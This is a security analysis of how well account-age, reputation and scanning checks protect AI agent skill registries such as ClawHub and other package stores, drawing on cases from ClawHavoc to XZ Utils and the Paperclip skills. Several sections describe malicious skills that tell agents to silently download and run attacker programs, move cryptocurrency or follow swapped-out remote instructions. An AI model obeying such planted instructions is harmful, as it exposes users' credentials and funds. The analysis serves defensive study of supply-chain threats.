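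These labels are less reliable for synthetic identities, because there may be no victim to complain and a bust-out looks like an ordinary customer who can't pay. The Federal Reserve's *Data strategy for reporting synthetic identity fraud* advises lenders to separate synthetic identity fraud from ordinary defaults when they review credit losses. Riley's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in U.S. Payments* cites data suggesting that misclassified fraud may inflate recorded credit losses by 20%. Registries have a similar problem with most victims. People whose agent leaked a password get no statement listing the theft, and they may never connect a later break-in with a skill they installed months before.

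Banks must check who their customers are, so most accounts can be traced to a legal person. A money mule risks a police investigation under their own name, which makes renting out a bank account riskier than selling a GitHub login. Synthetic identities are dangerous because they remove the link between an account and a legal person. Skill marketplaces generally start without that link.

Issuers also have a strong reason to notice when account age stops working, because they often pay for the fraud themselves when they wrongly accept a shopper. When a registry wrongly accepts a publisher, the people who installed the skill bear most of the loss.

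## The ClawHub age rule and the attacks it met

In late January 2026, attackers uploaded many skills to ClawHub that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The episode is the best-documented test of an age rule for publishers of agent extensions. Security researchers counted the malicious skills and the accounts behind them, and OpenClaw's documents show which checks the registry had then and which it added later.

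### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw had just become popular under an earlier name, ClawdBot. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January and 386 more between 31 January and 2 February. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills and named the campaign ClawHavoc on 1 February. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that by 5 February researchers had linked 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

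The attackers tried to get users to install malware themselves rather than exploiting a flaw in the software. A typical skill in the first wave contained 500 to 700 lines of convincing instructions for trading cryptocurrency, with repeated warnings that it would not work until the user installed an extra login tool. On a Mac, the instructions supplied a command that displayed an Apple web address but fetched a program from the attackers' server and ran it. On Windows, they linked to a password-protected archive. The Mac program appears to have searched for cryptocurrency wallets, browser passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials.

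OpenSourceMalware found many of the harmful commands in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, where ClawHub had no scanner looking for them. OpenClaw's *Threat Model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026), dated 4 February, is the community's list of the project's risks, based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to this document, the registry's filter compared a skill's name, summary, metadata and file paths with a short list of suspicious words and never examined the code. OpenClaw rated this filter's effectiveness as low and the age check's as medium, so the age rule was one of the main obstacles to a malicious publisher.

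In both counts, one account published most of the skills. In OpenSourceMalware's count, it published 354 of the 386, and six others published the remaining 32. In the larger count, the busiest account published 677 skills, or 57% of the total, and the other 11 averaged about 46 each. That one account raises the overall average to 99. If the attackers had paid $20 for it, they would have added only about three cents to the cost of each skill it published.

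ClawHub also accepted near copies. One account published 28 versions of the same "auto-updater" skill, each with a different random ending to its name. If ClawHub had limited new publishers to five skills a day, that account could have published at most 15 skills from 31 January to 2 February instead of several hundred. ClawHub deleted the account, but when OpenSourceMalware wrote its report, most of the malicious skills were still in OpenClaw's public GitHub copy of the registry.

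### The unknown age of the accounts

We can't tell whether the age rule hampered ClawHavoc without knowing how old the 12 GitHub accounts were when they first published. OpenSourceMalware gives no creation dates for the seven accounts it lists, and we have found no published ages for the 12 elsewhere.

Secondhand reports disagree about where the accounts came from. VPNCentral says the attackers signed up as developers in late January, which could mean that they created new GitHub accounts or only that they first signed in to ClawHub then. SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc*, a company blog post, describes the 12 publisher accounts as compromised, which would mean the attackers took over other people's accounts. OpenSourceMalware lists newly created accounts among general warning signs, which slightly favours VPNCentral's version.

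The rule's start date is also unclear. The earliest dated copy, in OpenClaw's documentation, is from 2 February, the last day of the second wave. If ClawHub introduced the rule in response to the attacks, the first two waves don't test it. If the rule was already in force, the attackers who published on 27 January must have used accounts that existed by 20 January. They could have opened these accounts in advance, bought them or stolen them.

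ClawHub probably has much of the missing data. Its release notes for 3 June mention a tool that fills in missing entries in its stored record of account ages (ClawHub, 2026). The registry could use this record to compare how old the accounts of banned publishers and other publishers were when they first released a skill. For any age limit, this would show how many known attackers and how many honest newcomers the rule would have stopped. The comparison would leave out attackers whom ClawHub never caught.

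### From seven days to fourteen

Sometime between early February and April 2026, ClawHub doubled the waiting period to 14 days. An April 2026 copy of a guide that a user published on ClawHub quotes the error message "GitHub account must be at least 14 days old". The current version of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* confirms the limit and names the function in the registry's code that enforces it. A May copy of OpenClaw's page about ClawHub still gave one week, so the documentation seems to have been out of date.

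According to the guide, ClawHub sometimes showed people with new accounts a message that they had made too many requests and should retry in 40 to 55 seconds, when the actual wait could be up to two weeks. An honest newcomer who believed the message could keep retrying without learning about the age rule. The guide also wrongly describes the rule as GitHub's own policy.

OpenClaw rated the check as medium in February and still does, adding that it "raises the bar for new attackers". As the cost model showed, a longer wait mainly delays the first attack. A campaign with only 12 accounts, all free, would have to wait another week.

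The June release notes also show that ClawHub looks up an account's age by GitHub's permanent account number. A username can pass from one account to another, so a search by name could return the age of the wrong account. ClawHub could use the same number to watch for changed usernames, described earlier as a sign that an account has been sold, but OpenClaw's documents don't mention such a check.

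### The checks ClawHub added

The February reports prompted ClawHub to start scanning skills. It now holds each release until the scans finish, so a malicious publisher who passes the age rule no longer reaches users immediately. The later section on release checks covers how accurate such scanners are.

ClawHub also hides everything a publisher has released after a match with a known malicious pattern, according to a May 2026 copy of its *Security + Moderation*. Anything the publisher uploads later starts out hidden too, until an administrator lifts the hold. This can make attacks more expensive, because a $20 account adds $4 to the cost of each skill if a scanner catches it after five skills, compared with three cents after 677. However, one false match can temporarily hide an honest publisher's whole catalogue.

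User reports are a weaker defence against bulk publishing. Under the rules from February 2026, ClawHub hides a skill after more than three users have reported it, and each user can have up to 20 active reports. Hiding all 354 skills from the busiest account in OpenSourceMalware's count would have taken 1,416 reports from at least 71 users. An attacker with four accounts could also hide an honest competitor's skill, though users who abuse reports risk a ban. OpenClaw's documents describe an age rule for publishing but don't mention one for reporting.

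OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids publishers from flooding the registry with near-identical skills and from creating or rotating accounts to evade bans and limits. It also bans listings whose main purpose is "account warming or farming", meaning tools that prepare accounts for later abuse. Neither rule prevents someone from opening a GitHub account and leaving it idle for two weeks.

The registry's daily check for publisher abuse applies only after publishing starts, and it normally leads first to a warning and a deadline. An attacker who publishes everything in three days might finish before the deadline, though OpenClaw doesn't promise a warning in obvious cases.

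### Attacks after February

Unit 42 reported in June 2026 on skills it had studied between February and May. Despite the scanners, it found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- One account published two skills for users of TradingView, a financial charting service, on 17 May. They used the same kind of fake installation step as ClawHavoc but a new server and a different password-stealing program.
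- A third skill carried a program from the earlier campaign, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. The security company JFrog had reported the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
- A fourth gave financial advice and made the agent recommend products through links that paid the publisher a commission.
- A fifth directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for a scheme to push up the price of a new token.

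OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted the skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't give the accounts' ages, but ClawHub was already enforcing the stricter 14-day limit in April. Unless ClawHub made an exception or the check failed, the account that published on 17 May was created by 3 May, and its operator met the rule by waiting or by using an older account.

OpenSourceMalware describes another 40 skills from two accounts in *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight*. All of them sent users to the same outside website for a supposedly required program. The attacker could change that program without publishing new versions of the skills, so checks on publishers and releases would not catch the change.

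| Skills counted | Malicious skills | Accounts | Most from one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware, to 2 February | 386 | 7 | 354 |
| VPNCentral, to 5 February | 1,184 | 12 | 677 |
| OpenSourceMalware, outside website | 40 | 2 | 37 |
| Unit 42, February to May, unblocked skills only | 5 | at most 4 | at least 2 |

Some of these groups may overlap. None of the attackers needed many accounts, which weakens an age rule because its burden falls on each account separately. The last row suggests that later attackers published fewer skills per account, as we would expect after ClawHub began scanning and hiding whole catalogues. But Unit 42 reported only the skills that got through, so we don't know how many others the same people tried to publish.

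### What a one-year rule would do

ClawHub could set a much longer minimum age. We can estimate how many honest people this would stop from the account ages that Liu and colleagues collected for *Agent Skills in the Wild*, published in January 2026. The median skill author's GitHub account was 8.5 years old, and 584 authors, or 11%, had accounts under a year old.

The 14-day rule affects few authors. If the ages of the 584 accounts under a year old were spread evenly, about 22 authors, or 0.4% of the total, would have accounts under 14 days old. The true number could be higher because some people open a GitHub account just to publish a skill, but they would only have to wait two weeks.

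A one-year rule would stop all 584 authors. The results below are for 100,000 publishers, assuming that 0.5% are malicious, that 80% of those use accounts under a year old, and that 11% of the honest ones do too. The first two percentages are invented. In the second column, the attackers have the same range of account ages as everyone else.

| | Attackers mostly use new accounts | Attackers' ages match everyone's |
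|---|---|---|
| Malicious publishers | 500 | 500 |
| Malicious publishers blocked | 400 | 55 |
| Malicious publishers let through | 100 | 445 |
| Honest publishers blocked | 10,945 | 10,945 |
| Share of blocked publishers who are malicious | 3.5% | 0.5% |

In the first column, the rule stops most attackers, but about 27 honest people have to wait for each attacker it blocks. Half of the blocked publishers would be malicious only if about 12% of all publishers were attackers. In the second column, attackers are as common among the blocked publishers as among all publishers, so blocking 11% of publishers at random would work equally well. If every attacker waited a year, the rule would block none of them.

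The one-year rule would also make honest newcomers wait far longer. If their account ages were spread evenly, the people it blocked would wait six months on average. Some would probably give up or publish somewhere with no age rule. More people may be affected now than Liu and colleagues' figures suggest, because OpenClaw became popular around the time they published and may have attracted people new to GitHub.

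The 100 attackers who still get through in the first column could also do a lot of harm, because one ClawHavoc account published 57% of the campaign's skills. If the busiest attackers have the oldest accounts, a rule that stops 80% of malicious accounts could stop far fewer than 80% of malicious skills.

### How the rule affects each kind of attacker

A bulk attacker with no old accounts has to wait 14 days before the first attack. The delay helps if defenders use it to improve their checks. ClawHub began to add its scanners only after researchers had reported the first attacks, so delaying ClawHavoc by two weeks might not have changed much. The rule is more useful against copycats. Someone who read about ClawHavoc on 1 February and opened a GitHub account that day would have had to wait until 8 February under the seven-day rule, or 15 February under the 14-day rule, while researchers were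 publishing the addresses and file fingerprints of the malware.

An attacker can pass the age check by waiting, and ClawHub's error message includes the exact limit. Neither the seven-day rule nor the 14-day rule requires a person to write code or do anything else that would give ClawHub more evidence about the account.

A buyer can avoid the wait by buying an old GitHub account, or can acquire a skill that already has users. According to OpenClaw's publishing guide, ClawHub lets an owner transfer a skill to another user, who normally has to accept it. The guide mentions no minimum account age for the recipient. To release a new version from their own account, the buyer would presumably still need a GitHub account at least 14 days old, but the account doesn't need any publishing history.

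ClawHub can see when a skill is transferred because the transfer happens inside the registry, unlike the private sale of a GitHub account. According to its release notes for 18 May, ClawHub now cancels pending transfers if the requester is inactive or if the skill is hidden, removed or malicious (ClawHub, 2026). It could also hold the first update after any transfer for closer review, without making ordinary authors wait. A buyer could avoid that review by buying the owner's whole account.

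An age rule does not stop a hijacker who steals an old account. If hijackers picked skill authors at random from Liu and colleagues' study, the stolen accounts would have a median age of 8.5 years, and about 89% would pass a one-year rule (second column of the table above). Hijackers can also choose their victims, and they have good reason to prefer older accounts with popular skills.

ClawHub relies on GitHub to confirm who a publisher is, so a thief who can sign in to someone's GitHub account can also publish as that person. OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting* describes two ways to sign in from the command line:

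- The program displays a link and a code, and the publisher approves the code in a browser on any device. An attacker could start this process and trick a publisher into approving it, without ever learning the GitHub password.
- The publisher creates a ClawHub token for programs that run unattended. Anyone who copies this token can use it until somebody revokes it, even if the owner's GitHub password and second login step are secure.

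Publishers often store these credentials where malware can find them. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the ClawHub command-line program saves its login token in a configuration file. The user guide from April recommends storing a GitHub token in a file that the computer reads whenever a terminal opens. ClawHub's automated review of that guide warned that this could expose the token.

The malware in the ClawHavoc skills appears to have looked for this kind of file. If a publisher installed one of those skills, an attacker could have stolen the credentials needed to release another malicious skill under the publisher's name. The published reports on ClawHavoc don't show that this happened, but attackers have done it elsewhere. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, attackers collected publishing credentials in one attack on 11 May 2026 and used them on 18 May to release a malicious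 extension for the code editor VS Code through a verified publisher's account.

OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* lists stealing an account and deceiving a skill's owner as ways to send a malicious update to existing users, and rates the remaining risk as high. It lists fingerprints of each version and new scans of every update as the current safeguards. The age check appears only under the separate threat of an attacker who opens an account to publish a malicious skill. OpenClaw recommends signing updates, adding a way to return to an earlier version, and letting users stay on a version they choose.

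## Publishers who behaved well before they attacked

Seven cases between 2018 and 2026 show what attackers gained by keeping their work harmless at first, for periods ranging from two days to about five years. One of the seven was an experiment by a security company.

### Strangers who offered to help

The JavaScript library event-stream helps programs handle streams of data. In 2018 people downloaded it more than a million times a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, although its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed Tarr and offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the right to publish it.

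The stranger, right9ctrl, first made some ordinary improvements to event-stream. On 9 September 2018, right9ctrl released a version that depended on another small package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. A new version of flatmap-stream with malicious code followed on 5 October. Because event-stream accepted any compatible version of flatmap-stream, npm fetched the malicious one for new installations without any change to event-stream.

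The code ran only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys of users with large balances. It relied on an outdated encryption function that triggered a warning in unrelated programs. On 20 November a user named Ayrton Sparling traced and reported the problem. The wallet's maker told users to move their money, and the amount stolen seems never to have become public.

Attackers still exploit version ranges in this way. Microsoft (2026) analysed altered packages from Mastra, a toolkit for building agents. The packages depended on an imitation of a popular date library and allowed version 1.11.21 or any later compatible one, so npm installed the malicious 1.11.22.

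The attack on XZ Utils took much longer. Nearly every Linux system includes this set of compression tools. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was overstretched. Somebody using the name Jia Tan opened a GitHub account in January 2021 and sent the project a harmless patch on 29 October that year. In 2022 several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to get help. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and was releasing new versions by 2023.

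On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

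Tarr gave event-stream away after a short exchange, while Collin shared control after Jia Tan had done many months of useful work. More scrutiny of Jia Tan's early patches would probably not have helped, because they did what they were supposed to do.

### An MCP server with two clean days

In September 2025 a publisher called phanpak released an npm package named postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. The company had published its own MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, so the name was available there. phanpak copied the official code.

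Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 of the package to 15 September and 1.0.18 to 17 September. The first 15 versions were clean. In version 1.0.16, also released on 17 September, one added line sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Koi Security, which found the backdoor, says its software flagged the change in behaviour between versions. By 25 September the publisher had deleted the package from npm, but existing installations kept copying emails.

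Koi Security describes postmark-mcp as part of developers' daily workflow, which seems unlikely for a package that was two days old when it turned malicious. The publisher had a longer record than the package. Snyk counted 31 other packages from the same account, and Koi Security describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub. A check of the publisher's history would probably have found nothing suspicious.

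The malicious line is well established. Snyk printed the code, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also dates the change to version 1.0.16. The damage is much less certain. Koi Security guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, including the clean versions, and mirrors and scanners may account for many of them.

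### Browser extensions that waited for years

A group that Koi Security calls ShadyPanda had the longest clean period. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda Takes its Time to Weaponize Legitimate Extensions* (2025), the group put five harmless browser extensions in Google's official store, three of them in 2018 and 2019. Google featured and verified at least one, Clean Master.

In mid-2024 an update added a backdoor to all five extensions, which had a combined total of about 300,000 installs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that each extension checked the group's server every hour for new code and ran it with full access to the browser. The code reported every website the user visited. If someone opened the browser's developer tools, the code switched to harmless behaviour. Koi Security exposed the group in December 2025, about 17 months after the update.

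In 2023 the group also published 145 extensions disguised as wallpaper and productivity tools, which secretly earned commissions when users shopped online. Stores removed many of its early extensions within weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*.

Most of this account relies on Koi Security's own claims. Microsoft supported part of the account when it told Infosecurity Magazine that it had removed all the extensions identified as malicious from its own store. The Hacker News cautions that the attackers may have inflated the download counts. A sale could also explain the five clean years. Owners sometimes sell browser extensions, and a group that bought Clean Master in 2023 might have left the same public record as one that had run it from the start.

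In a follow-up, Koi Security traced web addresses the group had reused and found more than 100 further extensions. It labels nine of them actively malicious and more than 85 dormant sleepers. The sleeper label is a prediction, since those extensions still contain clean code and Koi Security links them to the group through shared infrastructure. One of the malicious extensions waited three days after installation and then ran its hidden code on only about 10% of page loads, so a reviewer who tested it for an afternoon would not have seen that code run.

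### Editor extensions that start out harmless

Open VSX is a public registry of extensions for VS Code and similar code editors. Since at least October 2025, attackers have used it to spread GlassWorm, a family of password-stealing malware. In April 2026 the security company Socket identified 73 extensions on Open VSX that copied popular ones and were linked to the GlassWorm campaign. The publishers had released all of them at the start of that month, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Socket confirmed that six had already become malicious through updates and believes the other 67 were sleepers, extensions published as harmless so that a later update could add malware.

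The attackers have also kept malware out of the sleeper extensions altogether. An editor extension can list other extensions for the editor to install with it. According to The Hacker News (2026), harmless-looking extensions gained users and then added a malicious extension to their lists in later updates. A scanner that examined only the updated extension would find a new list entry and no malicious code.

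SecurityWeek reports that the GitHub accounts behind these sleepers were newly created and had only one or two public projects, each named with a string of eight characters. A registry could easily search for that pattern, although an attacker could change it just as easily. The evidence for the campaign comes mainly from Socket, which sells tools to detect such attacks, and the sleepers' bad intentions are again an inference.

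### Skills that changed after they were listed

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described an attacker, known on GitHub as karli-paperclip, who imitated the popular AI tool Paperclip. On 2 July the attacker registered a look-alike web address and copied Paperclip's public code, including its skills, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, had appeared on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the software company Vercel.

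On 11 July the attacker added the same installation guide to seven folders. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, but they directed the agent to the guide whenever Paperclip was missing. The guide contained a command for the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which a person who read only the main file would have missed. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program searched 127 places for SSH keys, cloud passwords and similar secrets.

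Six of the skills had 46,600 installs and were trending on the day they turned malicious. By 2 August the whole family showed more than 1.7 million installs. Several skills showed nearly 300,000 each, so the total may represent roughly 300,000 installations of the same set. Zenity Labs does not know how many separate people were affected.

The same attacker also published two packages that were malicious from the start on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, on 13 and 20 July. Outside researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious, until researchers at Zenity Labs ran a large batch of skills in a test environment while preparing a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours.

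This comparison suggests that a clean start helped, but the registries also differ, since several independent groups watch new PyPI packages and fewer people may have been checking skills.sh. The removals and the public records of the PyPI packages provide evidence of the campaign beyond Zenity's own report. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names that it believes attackers were keeping for later.

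The security company AIR showed in June 2026 that a skill can turn without any change to its files. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the experiment from AIR's report and the traces on GitHub. AIR wrote a skill that designed web pages with Stitch, a Google product. The skill's instructions worked like this:

1. The agent should read the Stitch documentation and treat it as the authority on how to install the software.
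2. If the software was missing, the agent should install it without troubling the user.
3. The links to the documentation, at the end of the file, led to an address that AIR controlled.

The linked page was harmless during the review. AIR then replaced its contents, and agents that followed the skill got new instructions. An honest author might write the same three steps for a new product, so the address was the only flaw in the file. Other attackers had already sent users of ClawHub skills to outside websites for the same purpose.

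AIR got the skill into an established collection through a pull request, a proposed change to someone else's project. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram and that it passed every scanner AIR tried. The replacement instructions only collected the user's email address. AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, is the only source for the claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Hoppe confirmed that the skill file was still online on 23 September.

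AIR has also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installs, that draw instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE. Most are probably not malicious, since linking to documentation is normal. But whoever controls one of those sources could do what AIR did.

### Which age rule would have stopped them

Suppose a registry checks the publisher's account age at every release. If the account was *a* days old at the first harmless release and the attacker then behaved well for *c* days, a minimum age of *W* days blocks the malicious release only if

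*W* > *a* + *c*.

Every day of good behaviour therefore also helps the account pass the age check. The table gives the clean period and, where possible, the age of the account when the attack began. AIR's skill is not in the table because its file never changed.

| Case | First harmless step | Clean period | From attack to discovery | Account age at the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | 9 September 2018 | 26 days | 46 days | Unclear, at least a month |
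| XZ Utils | 29 October 2021 | 2 years 4 months | 34 days | 3 years 1 month |
| postmark-mcp | 15 September 2025 | 2 days | 8 days at most | Unclear, 31 other packages |
| ShadyPanda, three oldest extensions | 2018–19 | About 5 years | About 17 months | About 5 years or more |
| GlassWorm, six extensions | Early April 2026 | Under a month | Under a month | Probably weeks |
| Paperclip skills | 5 July 2026 | 6 days | 3 weeks | 9 days, if new on 2 July |

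ClawHub's 14-day rule would have blocked the Paperclip attack as it happened, if the GitHub account was new when its activity began on 2 July. It might also have blocked some of the GlassWorm extensions. A one-year rule would have blocked both, and perhaps event-stream if right9ctrl's account was recent. The minimum account age would need to exceed three years to stop Jia Tan and five years to stop ShadyPanda. Even the one-year rule would shut out about 11% of skill authors.

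None of the attackers in the table faced such a rule, and most could have adapted easily. Under a 14-day rule, the Paperclip attacker could have listed the skills on 16 July instead of 5 July, which would have delayed the attack from 11 to 22 July. The attacker could have avoided that delay by opening the account 11 days earlier.

The rule would also have checked the wrong account in AIR's experiment. Users got the skill from the owner of the collection, whose account and reputation were already established. AIR only had to convince that owner, as right9ctrl convinced Tarr. The rule would have had a similar problem with event-stream, because the malicious code came from a second package published by a different account.

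Most of the discoveries came from signs that had little to do with the publishers' identity, such as a stray warning, a slow login, a changed line of code and a test run of skills. GlassWorm is the main exception, because the new accounts with oddly named projects were a useful clue.

A rule based on the age of the package would do somewhat better against attackers who wait only a short time. A user who refused any package less than a week old would have avoided postmark-mcp for its first week, almost all of the time it was on npm. But the rule would not stop an old package that becomes malicious, unless it measured age from the release of each new version.

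### How common sleepers are

It is hard to find registry-wide figures on what share of malicious packages attack from their first version and what share turn malicious later. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) lists packages that turn malicious through updates as a known problem on PyPI but gives no figure for their share. Counts from individual campaigns vary too widely to estimate either share from them.

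| Campaign | Malicious when found | Still clean when found | Share still clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlassWorm, March 2026 | Nearly 100 | About 20 | About 17% |
| GlassWorm, April 2026 | 6 | 67 | 92% |
| ShadyPanda follow-up | 9 | More than 85 | About 90% |

The March figures come from SC Media. The counts in all three rows depend on when the researchers looked. If they had done the April count a month later, more of the 67 might have turned malicious. None of the rows shows how many of the malicious extensions began clean. The researchers also chose these campaigns because they already knew that the attackers used sleepers.

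By contrast, the 1,184 skills in ClawHavoc, a bulk campaign, appear to have carried their malware from the start. The six Paperclip skills would make up only 0.5% of a list combining the two.

Such lists probably undercount sleepers, because researchers are more likely to find an extension that attacks at once. Let *p* be the true share of sleepers among malicious extensions, *s* the share of sleepers that researchers find and *t* the share of immediate attackers that they find. Then

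apparent share of sleepers = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

Suppose there are 1,000 malicious extensions, of which 50 are sleepers. If researchers find 40% of the sleepers and 90% of the others, they find 20 sleepers and 855 immediate attackers. Sleepers then make up 2.3% of the malicious extensions found, although their true share is 5%.

Counting extensions also understates the harm from sleepers if each one reaches more people than an immediate attacker. Suppose each of the 950 immediate attackers in the example gets 50 installs before removal, and each of the 50 sleepers gets 2,000. The immediate attackers then get 47,500 installs and the sleepers get 100,000, or 68% of the total. If the true share of sleepers is 5%, they account for more than half of the installs once each gets more than 19 times as many as an immediate attacker.

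The real cases give only mixed support for a difference that large. ShadyPanda's five extensions averaged 60,000 installs, far more than most disposable malware is likely to get. But postmark-mcp had at most 1,643 downloads because its publisher attacked after two days, and the XZ Utils backdoor never reached the stable systems it was probably meant for, despite years of preparation. Waiting increases an attack's possible reach, but one curious engineer can still stop it.

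By contrast, a collection of well-known cases like this one makes patient attackers look more common than they are. Security companies write long reports about a seven-year campaign, while a routine fake package may get only a database entry. Some malware also stays hidden for years without any known clean period. Toda and Mori mention a PyPI package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service, went unnoticed from March 2021 to November 2024, and had 37,100 downloads.

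Agent extensions are also too new for the record to show the longest waits before an attack. By December 2026, no skill can have been clean for more than about 14 months, so an attacker following Jia Tan's schedule would still be contributing useful work.

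## Downloads, stars, contributions and endorsements

An account ages on its own, but a skill gains downloads and stars only through the actions of other accounts. A track record might therefore be harder to fake than age. How much harder depends on how easily an attacker can generate those downloads and stars.

### What ClawHub's counts predict

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, copied the ClawHub registry's public listings on 22 June 2026 and found 65,175 of them, up from 33,399 in March. Of these, 77.86% had no stars or comments. If ClawHub required one star or comment before showing a skill in search, it would hide more than three-quarters of its catalogue, yet an attacker could meet the requirement with one extra account.

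The median listing had 515 downloads, while most skills had no stars. Either hundreds of people used a typical skill without reacting to it, or many downloads came from programs that copy or scan the whole registry. The download count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of each skill for signs of privileged access, such as shell commands, network addresses or mentions of passwords. At least one sign appeared in 85.06% of the 64,324 skills they could read. Nearly all the matches came from text patterns, so they show that a skill mentions such an action, not that it does harm. Because most skills had at least one sign, a moderator could not use the signs alone to pick out the few that need a closer look.

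To see whether a skill's record predicts whether it stays listed, Xiong and Zhang checked which June listings remained on 14 July. They tested seven features: downloads, having any stars, having several versions, the number of versions, the number of files, having scripts, and the number of scripts. Across the whole registry, all seven were at least slightly higher among the 97.54% of skills that remained. For example, a randomly chosen remaining skill had more downloads than a randomly chosen missing one about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

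Among the 31,031 skills created before the March cut-off, all seven associations turned negative, some only slightly. In this older group, the missing skill had more downloads about 68% of the time.

Skill age explains part of the reversal. About 3.3% of the skills created after the cut-off had disappeared by July, compared with 1.5% of the older ones, and newer skills have had less time to collect downloads. Across the whole registry, a high download count therefore partly reflects a skill's age.

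A skill that remains listed isn't necessarily safe. Owners delete harmless skills they no longer want, while a malicious skill stays up until somebody notices it. The oversized skill that JFrog reported in March was still available in mid-May, so this measure would have counted it as safe for two months. Moderators may also check popular skills more closely, which could explain why the older missing skills had more downloads.

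### Scores that attackers can raise

A registry could combine many weak signals into one score, hoping that an attacker won't fake them all. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) examined one such score, SourceRank, which the website Libraries.io calculates for software packages by adding up 18 metrics. The researchers found a way to manipulate nearly all of them.

| Metrics | Points | How an attacker gets or keeps the points |
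|---|---|---|
| Basic information, source repository, readme file | 1 each | Write a description and link to a famous project's repository |
| Stars, contributors | log₁₀ of the stars, half of log₁₀ of the contributors | Use the same link, or create fake accounts |
| Several versions, standard version numbers, version 1.0.0 or higher, a release in the past six months | 1 each | Publish a few harmless releases |
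| "Not brand new" (at least six months old) | 1 | Publish a harmless version and wait |
| Dependent packages, dependent repositories | Twice log₁₀ of the packages, log₁₀ of the repositories | Publish many packages that depend on this one |
| Subscribers on Libraries.io | Half of log₁₀ | Create fake accounts |
| Only test versions, outdated dependencies | −1 each | Avoid both |
| Deprecated, unmaintained, removed | −5 each | Leave the first two unset and hide the malicious code |

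Libraries.io doesn't check whether a package belongs to the repository it links to. One malicious package in the study, frexco-pip-requests, linked to the repository of requests, a popular Python library with more than 50,000 stars and 600 contributors. By the formulas in the table, that link could add about 4.7 points for stars and 1.4 for contributors, along with up to three for the basic information, repository and readme. A few quick releases would add four more, for a total of about 13 on the first day, compared with an average of 7.75 for honest packages.

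Montaruli and colleagues rate the "not brand new" metric among the four hardest to manipulate, because the attacker has to wait six months. But an attacker can create many packages at once and leave them alone, as with idle accounts. Meeting the metric also earns only one point, the same as including a readme file.

To test the score on new software, the researchers collected 48,711 packages that people uploaded to PyPI between October and December 2024. These had 122,398 releases between them. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

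F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best possible cut-off gave an F1 of 14.87%. With that score, if a detector caught half of the malicious packages, only about 9% of the packages it flagged would be malicious.

SourceRank did far better on an older collection, reaching 94.5%. PyPI had already removed the malicious packages in that collection, so their scores included the five-point penalty for removal. Of the 210 malicious packages in the new collection that had a score, Libraries.io had marked only six as removed five months after data collection ended. When the researchers applied the penalty by hand, F1 rose to 80%, but the penalty applies only after a package has been removed, when users can no longer download it. Malicious packages also made up nearly half of the older collection and only 0.4% of the new one, and a smaller share lowers precision at any given recall.

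Simpler metadata has the same weakness. In *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2024) compared about 1,000 malicious packages with 50,000 legitimate ones. About 37% of the malicious packages had no description, and only 30% linked to a website or repository, compared with 91% of the legitimate ones. They warn that these clues would stop working as soon as attackers learned about them, since anyone can write a description.

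A package's age doesn't help much as a check when an attacker wants the package to look old, because age can only go up. Stars have to come from other accounts, but they don't help much if the attacker controls those accounts too. Both look harder to manipulate than a description, which a publisher can rewrite at any time.

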